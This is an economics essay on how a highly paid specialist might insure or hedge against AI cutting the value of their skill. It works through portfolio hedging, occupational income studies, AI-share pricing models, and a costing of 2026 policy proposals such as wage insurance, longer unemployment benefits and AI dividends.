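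Members would have to commit before anyone knew who would earn the most, and the pool would need to verify incomes for decades and prevent buyouts like those at Yale. This would be difficult for a private pool, but tax authorities already do much of it. An unmarried American taking the standard deduction would pay roughly $30,000 less federal income tax a year if their salary fell from $240,000 to $120,000. That is about a quarter of the lost salary, far more than the 5% ISA or the 10% pool would cover. People whose incomes rise also can't opt out of the tax.

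## Hedging a career with investments and broader skills

A specialist can hedge by choosing different investments or learning other skills, without asking an insurer or investor to take on their risk. This could help even the consultant whose fees have halved, because nobody has to verify the loss. But an investment is a hedge only if it gains value when the skill loses value, and it is hard to know in advance which investments will.

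### Counting a career as part of a portfolio

Suppose someone has financial wealth F, and their future pay has a present value of H. They put a fraction x of F into some risky asset and keep the rest in the bank. If R is the asset's return and r is the percentage change in the value of their future pay, then, leaving out bank interest:

change in total wealth = xF × R + H × r

The risk in this sum, measured by its variance, is:

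x²F² × var(R) + 2xFH × cov(r, R) + H² × var(r)

The last term comes from the career alone, and the person can't reduce it, because they can't sell part of the career. The middle term depends on the covariance, which is positive if pay and the asset tend to fall together. In that case, owning more of the asset adds to the risk the person already has. If the asset tends to rise when pay falls, owning some of it reduces the total. The risk is smallest when:

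x = −(H ÷ F) × cov(r, R) ÷ var(R)

This is the hedging term. Most people also want some risky assets for the expected return, so they would add this term to the share they would hold if their pay were unrelated to the asset.

At 52, the example specialist's future pay is worth about $2.87 million before the skill loses value. Suppose the specialist is a surgeon with $1 million in savings, and the value of a surgeon's future pay tends to fall by 2% when shares in hospital companies fall by 10%. The covariance divided by the variance is then 0.2 and the hedging term is −0.57, so the surgeon should hold $573,000 less in hospital shares than someone whose pay is unrelated to them. If shares in a maker of surgical robots tend to rise by 10% when the surgeon's future pay loses 2% of its value, the surgeon should hold $573,000 more of those shares.

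The adjustment shrinks as retirement approaches. At 62, with only five years of pay left, it would be about $220,000.

Hedging a career also matters most to people with little money to invest. A 30-year-old surgeon may have very large future earnings but almost no savings. Baby boomers make up roughly 20% of Americans but control 54% of US stocks, according to Fortune (2026). Younger specialists mostly can't afford a hedge large enough to protect their future earnings, which is one argument for publicly funded capital accounts.

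### How occupational pay has moved with share prices

Davis and Willen, in *Occupation-Level Income Shocks and Asset Returns*, call the risk that comes with a job an "endowed exposure". Investors should subtract it from the exposure they want and buy only the difference. To measure it, Davis and Willen used US survey data from 1967 to 1994 on ten occupations, including accountants, electrical engineers, nurses and truck drivers. They adjusted pay for age, sex and education, then compared each year's unexpected change in an occupation's pay with the returns on various assets.

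A typical surprise was between 2.9% and 6.9% of annual pay. Because many surprises lasted, a typical surprise of $1,080 for a 30-year-old accountant changed the present value of future pay by about $21,600, or 87% of a year's earnings.

Pay in none of the ten occupations had a statistically significant connection with the overall stock market. An ordinary index fund would therefore have been neither a good hedge nor especially dangerous. A portfolio that gains when small companies outperform large ones was a better candidate, explaining at least 10% of the variation in pay in about half of the occupations. For accountants the figure was 14%, and their pay tended to fall when small companies did relatively well.

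Even 14% is a weak hedge, because it leaves risk, measured by the standard deviation, at √(1 − 0.14), or 93%, of what it was. For several occupations, a tailored mix of assets explained 20% or more, which would reduce the standard deviation by about 11% or more. Davis and Willen found nothing that worked for car mechanics. They also picked the mix that best fitted the past, so it would probably have done worse in later years.

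Shares in a worker's own industry can add to the risk of losing income or hedge against it, depending on what is changing the industry. A construction boom raises both electricians' pay and builders' profits, which is a reason for electricians to own fewer construction shares. But Davis and Willen point out that labor-saving technology can help shareholders and hurt workers. Trucking deregulation in the 1970s and early 1980s similarly helped many trucking firms and hurt many drivers. If automation replaces booms as the usual cause of change, shares that used to add to a worker's risk become a hedge, and workers who rely on old data won't learn this in time.

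AI may be causing such a shift. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in firms whose workers were most exposed to generative AI outperformed shares in the least exposed firms by 0.44% a day. Investors apparently expected many employers to gain from the technology, regardless of how it affected their workers.

The older evidence is of little use for understanding the highest-paid specialists. Davis and Willen left out doctors, dentists and lawyers because so many were self-employed. They also studied averages for whole occupations, which hide much of what happens to individuals.

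### Do people hedge their own jobs?

Betermier, Jansson and colleagues (2011), in *Hedging Labor Income Risk*, used Swedish records of what people earn and own to follow 3,815 households whose main earner changed industry between 2000 and 2001. They calculated how much pay typically varied in each industry, from metal recycling (the steadiest) to fund management (the least steady). They then looked at the share of each household's financial wealth in stocks and stock funds.

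Stock prices fell sharply in those years, which lowers the risky share of a household's investments even if the household doesn't trade. If half its money were in stocks, a 40% fall in the market would lower that share by 12.5 percentage points. Betermier and colleagues subtracted this effect to measure only what households had bought and sold. Households that moved to industries with less stable pay cut their risky investments. A move from metal recycling to fund management would have reduced the risky share by up to 35%, or about $15,600.

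Massa and Simonov (2003), in *Hedging, stock market participation and portfolio choice*, found that Swedish investors generally bought shares that rose and fell with their own incomes, which is the opposite of hedging. They favored companies close to their home or profession. Only the wealthy showed some evidence of hedging.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Betermier and colleagues mainly asked how much people held in risky assets, whereas Massa and Simonov asked which shares they chose. For example, an engineer who moves to a less secure industry might sell half of a stock fund but keep shares in a local engineering firm. When Betermier and colleagues compared different households at one point in time, they too found that people with less stable pay held less in funds but more in individual shares.

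Following the same household through a job change also removes the effect of lasting differences in taste. Someone who enjoys risk may choose both a volatile career and a volatile portfolio, so comparing different households can hide hedging. Massa and Simonov found a much weaker preference for familiar shares among people who had changed profession, moved or lost a job. In the job-change study, however, a new attitude to risk could have caused both the career move and the sale of shares. The study also measured how much pay varies, not whether it falls when shares do.

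Massa and Simonov (2006), in *Hedging, Familiarity and Portfolio Choice*, argue that buying familiar shares is a sensible use of information because it earned investors more than hedging would have. A radiologist may be a good judge of companies that sell scanners, but an extra percentage point or two of return is poor compensation if those shares collapse in the same year as the radiologist's pay.

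Later research finds more hedging. *Hedging Permanent Income Shocks* (2023) estimated how closely lasting changes in individual Dutch and American workers' earnings moved with the stock market. These estimates predicted whether people owned shares and how much they invested. *Countercyclical Income Risk and Portfolio Choices* (2021) sorted Swedish men into 327 groups by industry and education and measured whether large drops in income became more likely when share prices fell. This risk affected how much people held in shares, but the effect faded to zero among the wealthiest 30%.

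That fits the formula, because H ÷ F is small for the rich. But it seems to conflict with the earlier finding that only wealthy investors hedge. Perhaps wealthy people have better advice about which shares to own but less reason to reduce their total holdings.

The size of a possible loss matters as well as its timing. *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk* (Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza) models a rare event, such as disability or long-term unemployment, that destroys an unknown amount of human capital. People who face this risk should invest more cautiously early in their careers, even though most will never experience it. A young specialist who does not know whether AI will cut their pay by 10% or 70% is in much the same position.

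### Shiller's markets for occupational income

Ordinary shares are a poor hedge for a particular career, so Shiller proposed creating better ones. In his 1993 book *Macro Markets*, he described markets in long-term claims tied to income indexes, including indexes for occupations. He later proposed livelihood insurance, which would give workers a simpler way to use the same kind of index.

Suppose a patent attorney earning $240,000 a year sells a contract tied to average pay in the field. If the average falls by 30%, the attorney receives $72,000 a year. If it rises by 10%, the attorney pays $24,000 a year. Unlike insurance, such a contract might need no premium, since each side could gain or lose. But if AI makes some attorneys more productive and others redundant, average pay could rise by 10% while this attorney's pay halves. The attorney would then owe $24,000 on top of losing $120,000.

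Livelihood insurance would avoid that outcome because the attorney would owe only the premium, but it would still pay nothing in this case. Historical figures suggest that this basis risk would be large. Plumbing, the most volatile of Davis and Willen's occupations, had typical surprises of 6.9% of pay. If an index fell by twice that much, someone earning $240,000 would receive about $33,000, or 28% of the example specialist's annual loss. The index would have to fall by half to cover the full $120,000.

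The index also has to follow the same people over time, so that it doesn't rise just because the lowest earners leave. In 1998 Shiller and Ryan Schneider used a long-running survey of American households to build income indices that did this, but the survey followed only a few thousand families. An index for oral surgeons would need far more data, probably from tax records.

A market is conceivable because some buyers and sellers have opposite interests. A hospital group saves money when surgeons' pay falls, and it could promise surgeons some of that saving in return for protection against a rise. An ordinary insurer has no such saving to offset the claims and must hold capital against them. But the hospital group would have to commit for decades, and a group large enough to offer many contracts might also be large enough to influence the index.

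The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced futures based on Shiller's house-price indices in 2006, but trading remained thin. A market for the pay of a single small profession would have fewer traders, because far fewer people have a stake in it, and worse data, because pay is harder to measure there than house prices are. It would also face the same adverse selection as job-loss insurance.

### Can AI shares fill the gap?

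Without an occupational index, a specialist could buy shares in the companies that might make the skill less valuable. The basic problem, which Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas raised in 2012, is that new technology often enriches people who start new firms at the expense of existing workers and investors, and nobody can buy shares in a firm that doesn't exist yet. Shares in growing companies are a partial substitute, but they earn lower returns on average because they are useful as a hedge.

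In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. In the model, a typical household owns public shares, while a group of AI owners also holds private stakes. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden jump in AI productivity, which the paper calls a singularity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

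AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends. The jump raises their share to 32% and multiplies total dividends by 1.5, so their dividends grow by a factor of (0.32 ÷ 0.15) × 1.5, or 3.2. Other companies' dividends grow by a factor of only 1.2. The household is risk-averse enough to value an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much after the jump as before it, so it will pay a lot for shares that do well then.

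The table shows the price of $1 of annual dividends when there is no risk of human extinction.

| Yearly chance of the jump | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | $11.50 | $10.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | $21.20 | $12.30 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 2.0 |

If one jump in five caused human extinction, the ratio in the last row would fall from 2.0 to 1.7, because nobody would be left to use the hedge in those cases.

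AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a specification of about a page and a half and 25 tests to pass, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. He concedes in the preface that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written, and that the agents assigned to look for mistakes missed the error. The proposition addresses whether a household that cannot hedge would block AI development even when the economy as a whole would benefit. It fails because the specification left extinction risk in that part of the model.

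The error does not affect the share prices, and the figure for other shares is easy to check. With a 1% chance of the jump:

A = 0.9046 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2) = 0.930

price ÷ dividend = A ÷ (1 − A) = 13.3

The first number reflects how much the household discounts the future, given normal growth of 2% a year. Pricing AI shares takes a longer calculation, because each jump leaves them with less room to grow. The paper's simplified formula leaves this out and would give a price of about $76 instead of $26.50. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore change the result a lot.

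The evidence that real investors behave this way is weak. Chen's paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but higher profits could explain much of that. The S&P 500 also contains many AI companies, so someone with an ordinary index fund is already partly hedged.

If the model is right, the hedge is expensive. With a 1% chance of the jump, $716,000 of AI shares would pay about $27,000 a year in dividends, half of what the same amount of other shares would pay. The specialist would give up the other $27,000 every year until the jump came. That might still be a reasonable price for someone whose pay could halve, since the market price reflects the worries of a household that expects to lose only a quarter of its consumption.

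The premium depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy founders' stakes and other private shares. When an AI developer lists on the stock market, some of those stakes become available to anyone. In the model, a household that could buy all of them would be fully hedged, and most of the premium would disappear. Listings should therefore make the hedge cheaper and more complete. But founders usually keep large stakes, and early investors have often made much of their profit before a company lists. A listing also doesn't give investors a stake in competitors that nobody has founded yet.

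### How much the specialist would need to invest

The gain on the shares has to equal the $1.43 million loss:

amount invested = $1.43 million ÷ (final price ÷ initial price − 1)

| Change in share price | Amount needed to recover the full loss |
|---|---|
| Rises by half | $2.87 million |
| Doubles | $1.43 million |
| Triples | $716,000 |
| Rises fivefold | $358,000 |
| Rises tenfold | $159,000 |

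A 15% tax on the gain would raise the third figure to about $843,000. In Chen's model, if the jump had a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares would rise to about 2.4 times their previous price in the year it happened. The specialist would then need just over $1 million before tax.

Few people should put that much into one industry. A more plausible stake of $200,000 would gain $400,000 if the shares tripled, which would cover 28% of the loss. If they doubled, the gain would cover 14%. The specialist also has to buy before the rise, because the shares may already have tripled by the time AI has visibly damaged the profession.

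The shares could also fall while the skill loses value. This could happen if several companies sold equally good AI systems and competition drove their prices down to cost. A client who can get a contract drafted for $5 has no reason to pay an attorney $5,000, even if the AI company makes no profit. If the specialist invested $716,000 and the shares halved, the total loss would grow from $1.43 million to $1.79 million.

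Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes a sell-off that followed a widely read scenario from Citrini Research, in which AI destroys the business models of long-established companies. Most people had previously assumed that higher productivity and lower employment costs would be good for these companies' shares. A lawyer who owned the shares as a hedge against automation could lose both their job and their savings.

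Ordinary savings don't depend on guessing who will profit from AI. To build up $1.43 million over 20 years at a 3% return, the specialist would have to save about $53,000 a year, or 22% of pay. With only ten years to save, the specialist would need to set aside about $125,000 a year, more than half of pre-tax pay. The specialist keeps the money if the loss never comes, but after a loss the savings have to replace income as well as pay for retirement.

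People who fear losing their jobs to AI do not seem to be saving more. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reported a sharp rise in this worry, and worried workers expected to save less than other workers. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* suggests that their circumstances may explain this. Someone who expects to lose a job soon, or can barely pay the bills, has little chance to save.

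### General and vocational education

A broader education may make it easier to change occupations. Eric Hanushek and co-authors tested this in a 2017 study of adults in eleven countries. They compared the employment of people who had taken general courses with that of people who had taken vocational ones, at different ages:

change in advantage = (general − vocational employment rate at older ages) − (general − vocational employment rate at younger ages)

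In the study, general education became relatively more useful with age, most clearly in countries with large apprenticeship systems. People with vocational training found work more easily than people with general education when they were young, but were less likely to be employed later.

The comparison could mislead if schools changed over time, since the older people in the data studied decades before the younger ones. People who chose apprenticeships may also have gone into more physically demanding jobs. However, the researchers found the same pattern within groups of occupations in Germany and among Austrian workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed.

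This is encouraging for graduates, but a medical specialist has both a general education and many years of narrow training. The study also measured whether people had jobs, not how much they earned, so it would miss a loss like that of the example specialist, who stays employed but loses half their pay.

### The price of specializing less

Students could protect themselves by avoiding occupations that AI might disrupt. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models how risk-averse people choose what to train for when AI's effect on some careers is harder to predict than on others. In the model, uncertainty alone reduces employment in the least predictable path by up to 7%. If fewer people enter a field, those who do can usually ask for more money, as young Flash programmers did. Some of a specialist's high pay may therefore compensate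 them for a risk they chose to take.

Someone already in a specialty could keep up a second line of work instead. An anesthesiologist might spend a day a week on pain medicine, or a patent attorney might learn to run a small company. This costs money, because people usually earn most by doing what they do best. Kambourov and Manovskii estimate that five years in an occupation raise wages by 12% to 20%. At that rate, someone earning $240,000 owes about $26,000 to $40,000 of it to their most recent five years of experience, which is a rough measure of what they would lose by starting again. A second skill that takes up only part of the week should cost less.

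Suppose a second skill costs the specialist 5% of pay, or $12,000 a year, and raises the salary of the fallback job from $120,000 to $180,000. It then covers half of the loss, or $716,000. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how long the specialist maintains it before the main skill loses value. The table includes 3% interest on the lost pay.

| Years of lower pay before age 52 | Total cost at 52 | Chance of the loss needed to break even |
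|---|---|---|
| 5 | $64,000 | 9% |
| 10 | $138,000 | 19% |
| 25 | $438,000 | 61% |

A careful person might pay more than these odds suggest, since losing half of one's income hurts more than losing 5%. Still, it makes little sense to give up pay for an entire career because of a small risk at the end. Learning a second skill in mid-career costs much less, provided there is enough time to become good at it. It also lets specialists keep every extra dollar they earn, unlike an income pool or wage insurance.

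To work as a hedge, a second skill has to be different enough from the first that AI doesn't devalue both at once. A tax attorney will learn estate planning easily but may lose both kinds of work to the same software. Carpentry would be safer from that software, but almost none of the attorney's skill would carry over, and the pay would be much lower.

### A partner in another field

Two people who share their income also share their risk. If each earns $240,000 and one partner's pay halves, the household loses 25% of its income, while a single person would lose 50%. The loss is still $1.43 million, since the other partner doesn't reimburse any of it as an insurer would. But the household can keep paying the mortgage, and the partner who lost income can afford to look longer for a good job.

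A partner's income offers better protection when the two careers are unlikely to lose value at the same time. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of losing half their pay in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both lose it in the same year is 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years on average. For two translators of the same language, the chance could be close to 2%, or once in 50 years. A surgeon married to a patent attorney is better protected than two patent attorneys are, though one technology could affect both professions.

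A couple can also control moral hazard better than an insurer. Each partner usually knows whether the other is looking for work, and both benefit if one finds a well-paid job. But the arrangement covers only two people, and it may end in divorce when one of them needs it most.

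## Costed plans for workers displaced by AI

A government can spread career risk across all taxpayers, while a couple can spread it across only two careers. In 2026, politicians, think tanks and the AI developer Anthropic published plans to help workers displaced by AI. Few of these plans would cover more than a few percent of the example specialist's $1.43 million loss, and several don't include enough figures to calculate how much they would cover.

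Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills that explicitly addressed AI's effect on jobs, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI. These early bills were cautious and mainly concerned data collection and training. Until the autumn, plans to replace lost income came mostly from outside Congress.

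### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance has supporters in several camps. Robert Litan, who co-wrote the 1986 book that called it "earnings insurance", now proposes "transition insurance" in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends piloting wage insurance because pilots would be useful whether AI creates or eliminates many jobs.

In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose temporary federal payments to people over a certain age who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. They use a 56-year-old as an illustration but do not set the minimum age, the share of the loss covered or a cap. With the $10,000 cap from RTAA, the earlier trade program, the example specialist would recover 0.7% of the loss. Two years of uncapped payments at half the wage gap would cover 8%.

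Horwitz and Moller would fund their plan by taxing investment income at rates closer to those on wages, but with a separate standard deduction. A married couple with $10,000 of investment income would owe nothing on it, while a couple with $1 million would pay tax on $968,500. Horwitz and Moller estimate the change would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also end stepped-up basis, a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset. That could raise more than $200 billion over a decade.

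Together, the two changes would raise about $60 billion a year. That is enough to pay half the wage gap for one million people in the example specialist's position, but would leave nothing for the plan's apprenticeships, AI lessons in schools or better unemployment benefits.

Anthropic proposes different policies for different levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would offer capped, temporary wage insurance. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, wage insurance would have higher caps and last longer, but long-term benefits would gradually move toward the same amount for everyone. Anthropic argues that paying people according to their old salaries becomes harder to justify when displacement lasts for years.

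This would protect the specialist least during the longest part of the loss. If the common amount were a minimum income of $30,000 a year, someone earning $120,000 would presumably get nothing.

Anthropic would also give people investment accounts, with early priority for workers in occupations exposed to AI. A $10,000 deposit at age 42, growing 3% a year, would be worth about $13,400 at 52, or 0.9% of the specialist's loss. Anthropic acknowledges that these accounts grow too slowly to make up for a permanent job loss that happens soon.

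Anthropic sells AI, so it may prefer public compensation for displaced workers to restrictions on its products. The Sling, a website on competition policy, raises a similar suspicion about other plans, including a call for public wage insurance that it attributes to The Economist. But economists proposed wage insurance decades before today's AI companies existed. Anthropic also supports rules to slow displacement once unemployment reaches about 10%, provided they apply to every firm. It says it will pay its fair share but has not yet endorsed a particular tax.

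In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, a second program would guarantee people an income instead of insuring their previous one.

### Longer unemployment benefits

Ordinary unemployment benefits vary greatly between states. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. That comes to $3,300, or 0.2% of the specialist's loss.

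Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act with three other Democrats in October 2026. The bill would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, and workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks while retraining, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Blake also cites a Roll Call report that income support for people who retrain could last up to two years. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help gig workers and others whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

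At New York's 2016 maximum of about $420 a week, a year of benefits would come to $21,840, or 1.5% of the specialist's loss, and two years would cover about 3%. The new minimum standards could raise these amounts, but the specialist would still have to forgo the $120,000 job to collect them. Wyden has proposed a separate tax on data centers to help pay for assistance. Democrats did not control the Senate when he introduced the bill, so it had little chance of passing without Republican support.

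Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would make the technology industry pay into an AI Horizon Fund. Endorsements published by his office in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe training, national service jobs and unemployment benefits large enough to support a family while a worker looks for a job. These benefits could help a specialist through a long search, but they would not make up for lower pay afterward.

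Hertel-Fernandez argues that his plan for union-run benefits, "Solidarity Insurance", would strengthen unions and so give workers more say over how employers use new technology. The plan might then prevent some losses as well as compensate for them. But for someone earning $240,000, the limit on benefits matters more than who administers them. Sweden's union-linked funds replaced only 8% of a salary that high.

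### Payments to everyone

Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress in New York. It would pay Americans directly if AI "meaningfully displaces" workers, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. A tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code would fund it. The money would also pay for training and AI oversight.

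Bores compares the dividend to fire insurance, but fire insurance pays homeowners according to what they lost. If everyone received the same dividend, each $1,000 a year until age 67 would be worth about $11,900 to the specialist, or 0.8% of the loss. Unlike unemployment benefits, this payment would also go to the consultant whose fees have halved.

A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cover 12.5% of the specialist's loss. But it would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending other than defense and interest, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells AI, has expressed interest in a basic income.

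The table compares the main plans. The last column gives the share of the $1.43 million loss that each could cover.

| Plan | Who could collect | Main funding | Example specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Moller | Older workers in lower-paid jobs because of AI | Taxes on investments and inherited gains | 0.7% with RTAA's cap, 8% for two uncapped years at half the gap |
| Anthropic, at about 5% unemployment | Displaced workers in lower-paid jobs | Government, partly from savings on unemployment benefits | Depends on the cap, as above |
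| Wyden's bill | Unemployed workers, for longer if they retrain | Tax on data centers | 0% in the new job, about 3% for two years of retraining |
| Kelly's bill | Unemployed workers and trainees | AI industry | 0% from unemployment benefits in the new job |
| Bores's dividend | Americans generally | Tax on AI use and stakes in AI companies | 0.8% for each $1,000 a year |

### Waiting for unemployment to rise

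Automatic triggers would save Congress from having to pass a law during a crisis. The existing program for extending unemployment benefits has them, but Anthropic notes that they can take effect late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions as well.

But the national unemployment rate is a poor trigger for a specialist. The American labor force has roughly 170 million people, so if all 100,000 members of a profession lost their jobs at once, the rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. About 6 million people would have to become unemployed for the rate to go from 5% to Wyden's 8.5%.

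A profession could also lose half its pay without raising unemployment. Senator Warner's office's summary of another bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), includes the finding that AI has so far mainly changed jobs rather than directly eliminating them. The bill would help the government combine and publish data on AI's effects. Better data on pay could support a trigger for each occupation, although any such index would have basis risk.

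Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy debate about Chinese imports came after the damage had become entrenched. They suggest the government could introduce a small, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) now and expand it if necessary. Staff would then have experience with claims before a large number arrived. Waiting would make it easier to aim help at the right people, but the help might come too late for a specialist in their fifties.

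### Does it matter whether AI is the cause?

Investigators for TAA could compare a company's sales with imports before deciding whether trade had caused a layoff. Evidence that AI caused a layoff is less obvious. Suppose a law firm loses a major client, buys an AI system and dismisses a patent attorney in the same month. The firm may not know which event led to the dismissal. It might blame AI to impress investors, or avoid mentioning it if AI layoffs raised its taxes.

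GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace. Mistakes could be expensive. The economist Martha Gimbel gives the example of radiologists in *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist anymore, but demand for radiologists has since grown. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have helped a profession that did not need it.

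Gimbel therefore opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and would instead improve unemployment insurance, because it covers workers regardless of what caused their layoff. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly recommends larger and longer-lasting benefits and wider eligibility. It warns that a separate AI program would have trouble defining who qualifies and could lapse if Congress failed to renew it, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

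But unemployment insurance already fails to reach many unemployed people. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen in line with unemployment. Covering every cause of job loss also doesn't help someone who has found a new job at half their old pay. Wage insurance could cover every cause too, but Dynan and colleagues warn that this would cost more and could encourage people to move into worse jobs even where work is plentiful.

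Dynan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, which found that workers displaced by technology had larger long-term earnings losses than workers laid off for other reasons. This is one argument for treating technological displacement differently, but a program that pays according to the size of the loss would account for the difference without anyone having to prove the cause.

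Several of Kelly's supporters also argue that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. But this doesn't require separate benefits for workers displaced by AI, because Congress could tax AI companies and use the money to help everyone who loses a job.

Dynan and colleagues suggest using other evidence that a worker has suffered more than ordinary job turnover. This could be a mass layoff, falling employment in the worker's occupation, or much lower pay in a new job. The example specialist might fail the first two tests, because a hospital that dismisses one doctor has not made a mass layoff, and employment in a profession can stay steady while its pay falls. The third test would work better, since the specialist's pay has dropped by 50%.

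For the consultant, a program would also have to rule out shorter hours as the cause of the lost income. It could require evidence that fees had fallen throughout the profession, but it would then need good data on those fees.

### Should high earners qualify?

An uncapped program that paid half the wage gap would give the specialist $60,000 a year on top of a $120,000 salary. The bottom 90% of American workers earn about $45,000 on average, according to a 2026 column by the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards in Jewish World Review. Many taxpayers funding the program would therefore earn less than the specialist's benefit alone. Edwards argues that the best way to make AI less frightening is to improve conditions at the bottom of the labor market.

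Highly paid people also tend to have more savings and may find other work more easily. In a 2026 study that Dynan and colleagues describe, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated how well workers in different occupations could move to new jobs if AI displaced them. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were generally better able to adapt, but millions of exposed workers would struggle, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

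This is a good reason to help clerks first, but specialists may still need insurance. An occupation's average is a poor predictor of how a 52-year-old with an unusually narrow skill will fare. Workers who can find a new job may also earn less in it.

Payments based on old salaries raise another question of fairness. Suppose two people do the same $120,000 job. One used to earn $240,000 and receives wage insurance, while the other has always earned $120,000 and receives nothing. Dynan and colleagues suggest that taxes on employed workers could address this objection by making wage insurance more like Social Security, where people contribute before they claim.

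Existing unemployment taxes would give a specialist only a weak claim to larger benefits. The federal tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, so an employer owes the same amount for someone earning $240,000 as for someone earning $40,000. A new program could charge high earners according to the benefits they might receive. If the example loss had a 1% chance of happening each year, two years of uncapped cover at half the wage gap would cost about $1,150 a year, or 0.5% of salary. Cover until age 67 would cost about $7,200 a year, or 3%. These figures exclude administrative costs and the effect of insurance on behavior.

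### Insurance and the choice to specialize

Insurance could also benefit society by encouraging people to learn valuable but risky skills. Suppose a student can choose a secure career that pays $210,000 or a narrow specialty that pays $240,000 but has a 20% chance of paying half that. The specialty pays $216,000 on average. But to a student who dislikes halving their income as much as they would like doubling it, the specialty is worth about the same as a guaranteed $209,000, so they choose the secure career.

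Now suppose an insurer covers half of the possible $120,000 loss for a fair premium of $12,000 a year. The student would have $228,000 if the skill kept its value and $168,000 if it didn't. To the student, that prospect is worth about as much as a guaranteed $214,000, so the student chooses the specialty.

The result depends on who pays the premium. If the chance of the loss were 30%, the specialty would pay only $204,000 on average, less than the secure career. Charging the student a fair premium would discourage them from choosing the specialty. Free cover would make it look as good as a guaranteed $220,000 and attract the student to the less productive career. Taxpayers can reasonably compensate a 52-year-old who had no way to foresee AI, but promising free cover to new students could draw too many of them into endangered professions.

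### Would people stop working?

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and former senator Phil Gramm oppose any expansion of the safety net. They argue that earlier programs did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else, and they warn that new ones could idle millions of people who would otherwise move to more productive work.

The evidence on retraining partly supports them, since the results are mixed and often disappointing. Generous unemployment benefits can also slow a job search. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found unemployed people look harder and accept lower wages when their benefits are about to run out.

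State benefits usually replace about half of the old wage, up to a cap. Without the cap, the specialist would receive $120,000 a year for not working, the same as the new job pays. Wage insurance would raise the specialist's income in the new job to $180,000 a year and pay nothing if the specialist didn't work.

Solon and Gramm may also be too optimistic about how displaced workers fare without help, even when the economy adapts. Dynan and colleagues describe research on American telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches in the early twentieth century. Ten years later, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Places hit by Chinese imports generally recovered the lost jobs, but new workers filled almost all of them.

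Longer benefits also do less harm when jobs are scarce. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Marinescu considers the usual worries about work incentives less relevant if AI causes a lasting shortage of jobs. But a program designed for such a shortage would be a poor permanent response to the loss of one profession in an otherwise strong economy.

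### How design changes the cost

Suppose one million people are collecting wage insurance at any given time. Each has gone from a $160,000 job to a $100,000 one, a wage gap of $60,000. The table compares the cost of paying them with what the example specialist would get over two years.

| Payment each year | Annual cost for one million people | Value to the specialist | Share of the $1.43 million loss |
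|---|---|---|---|
| Half the wage gap | $30 billion | $115,000 | 8% |
| Half the gap, up to $10,000 | $10 billion | $19,000 | 1.3% |
| Half of any loss beyond 20% of old pay | $14 billion | $69,000 | 4.8% |

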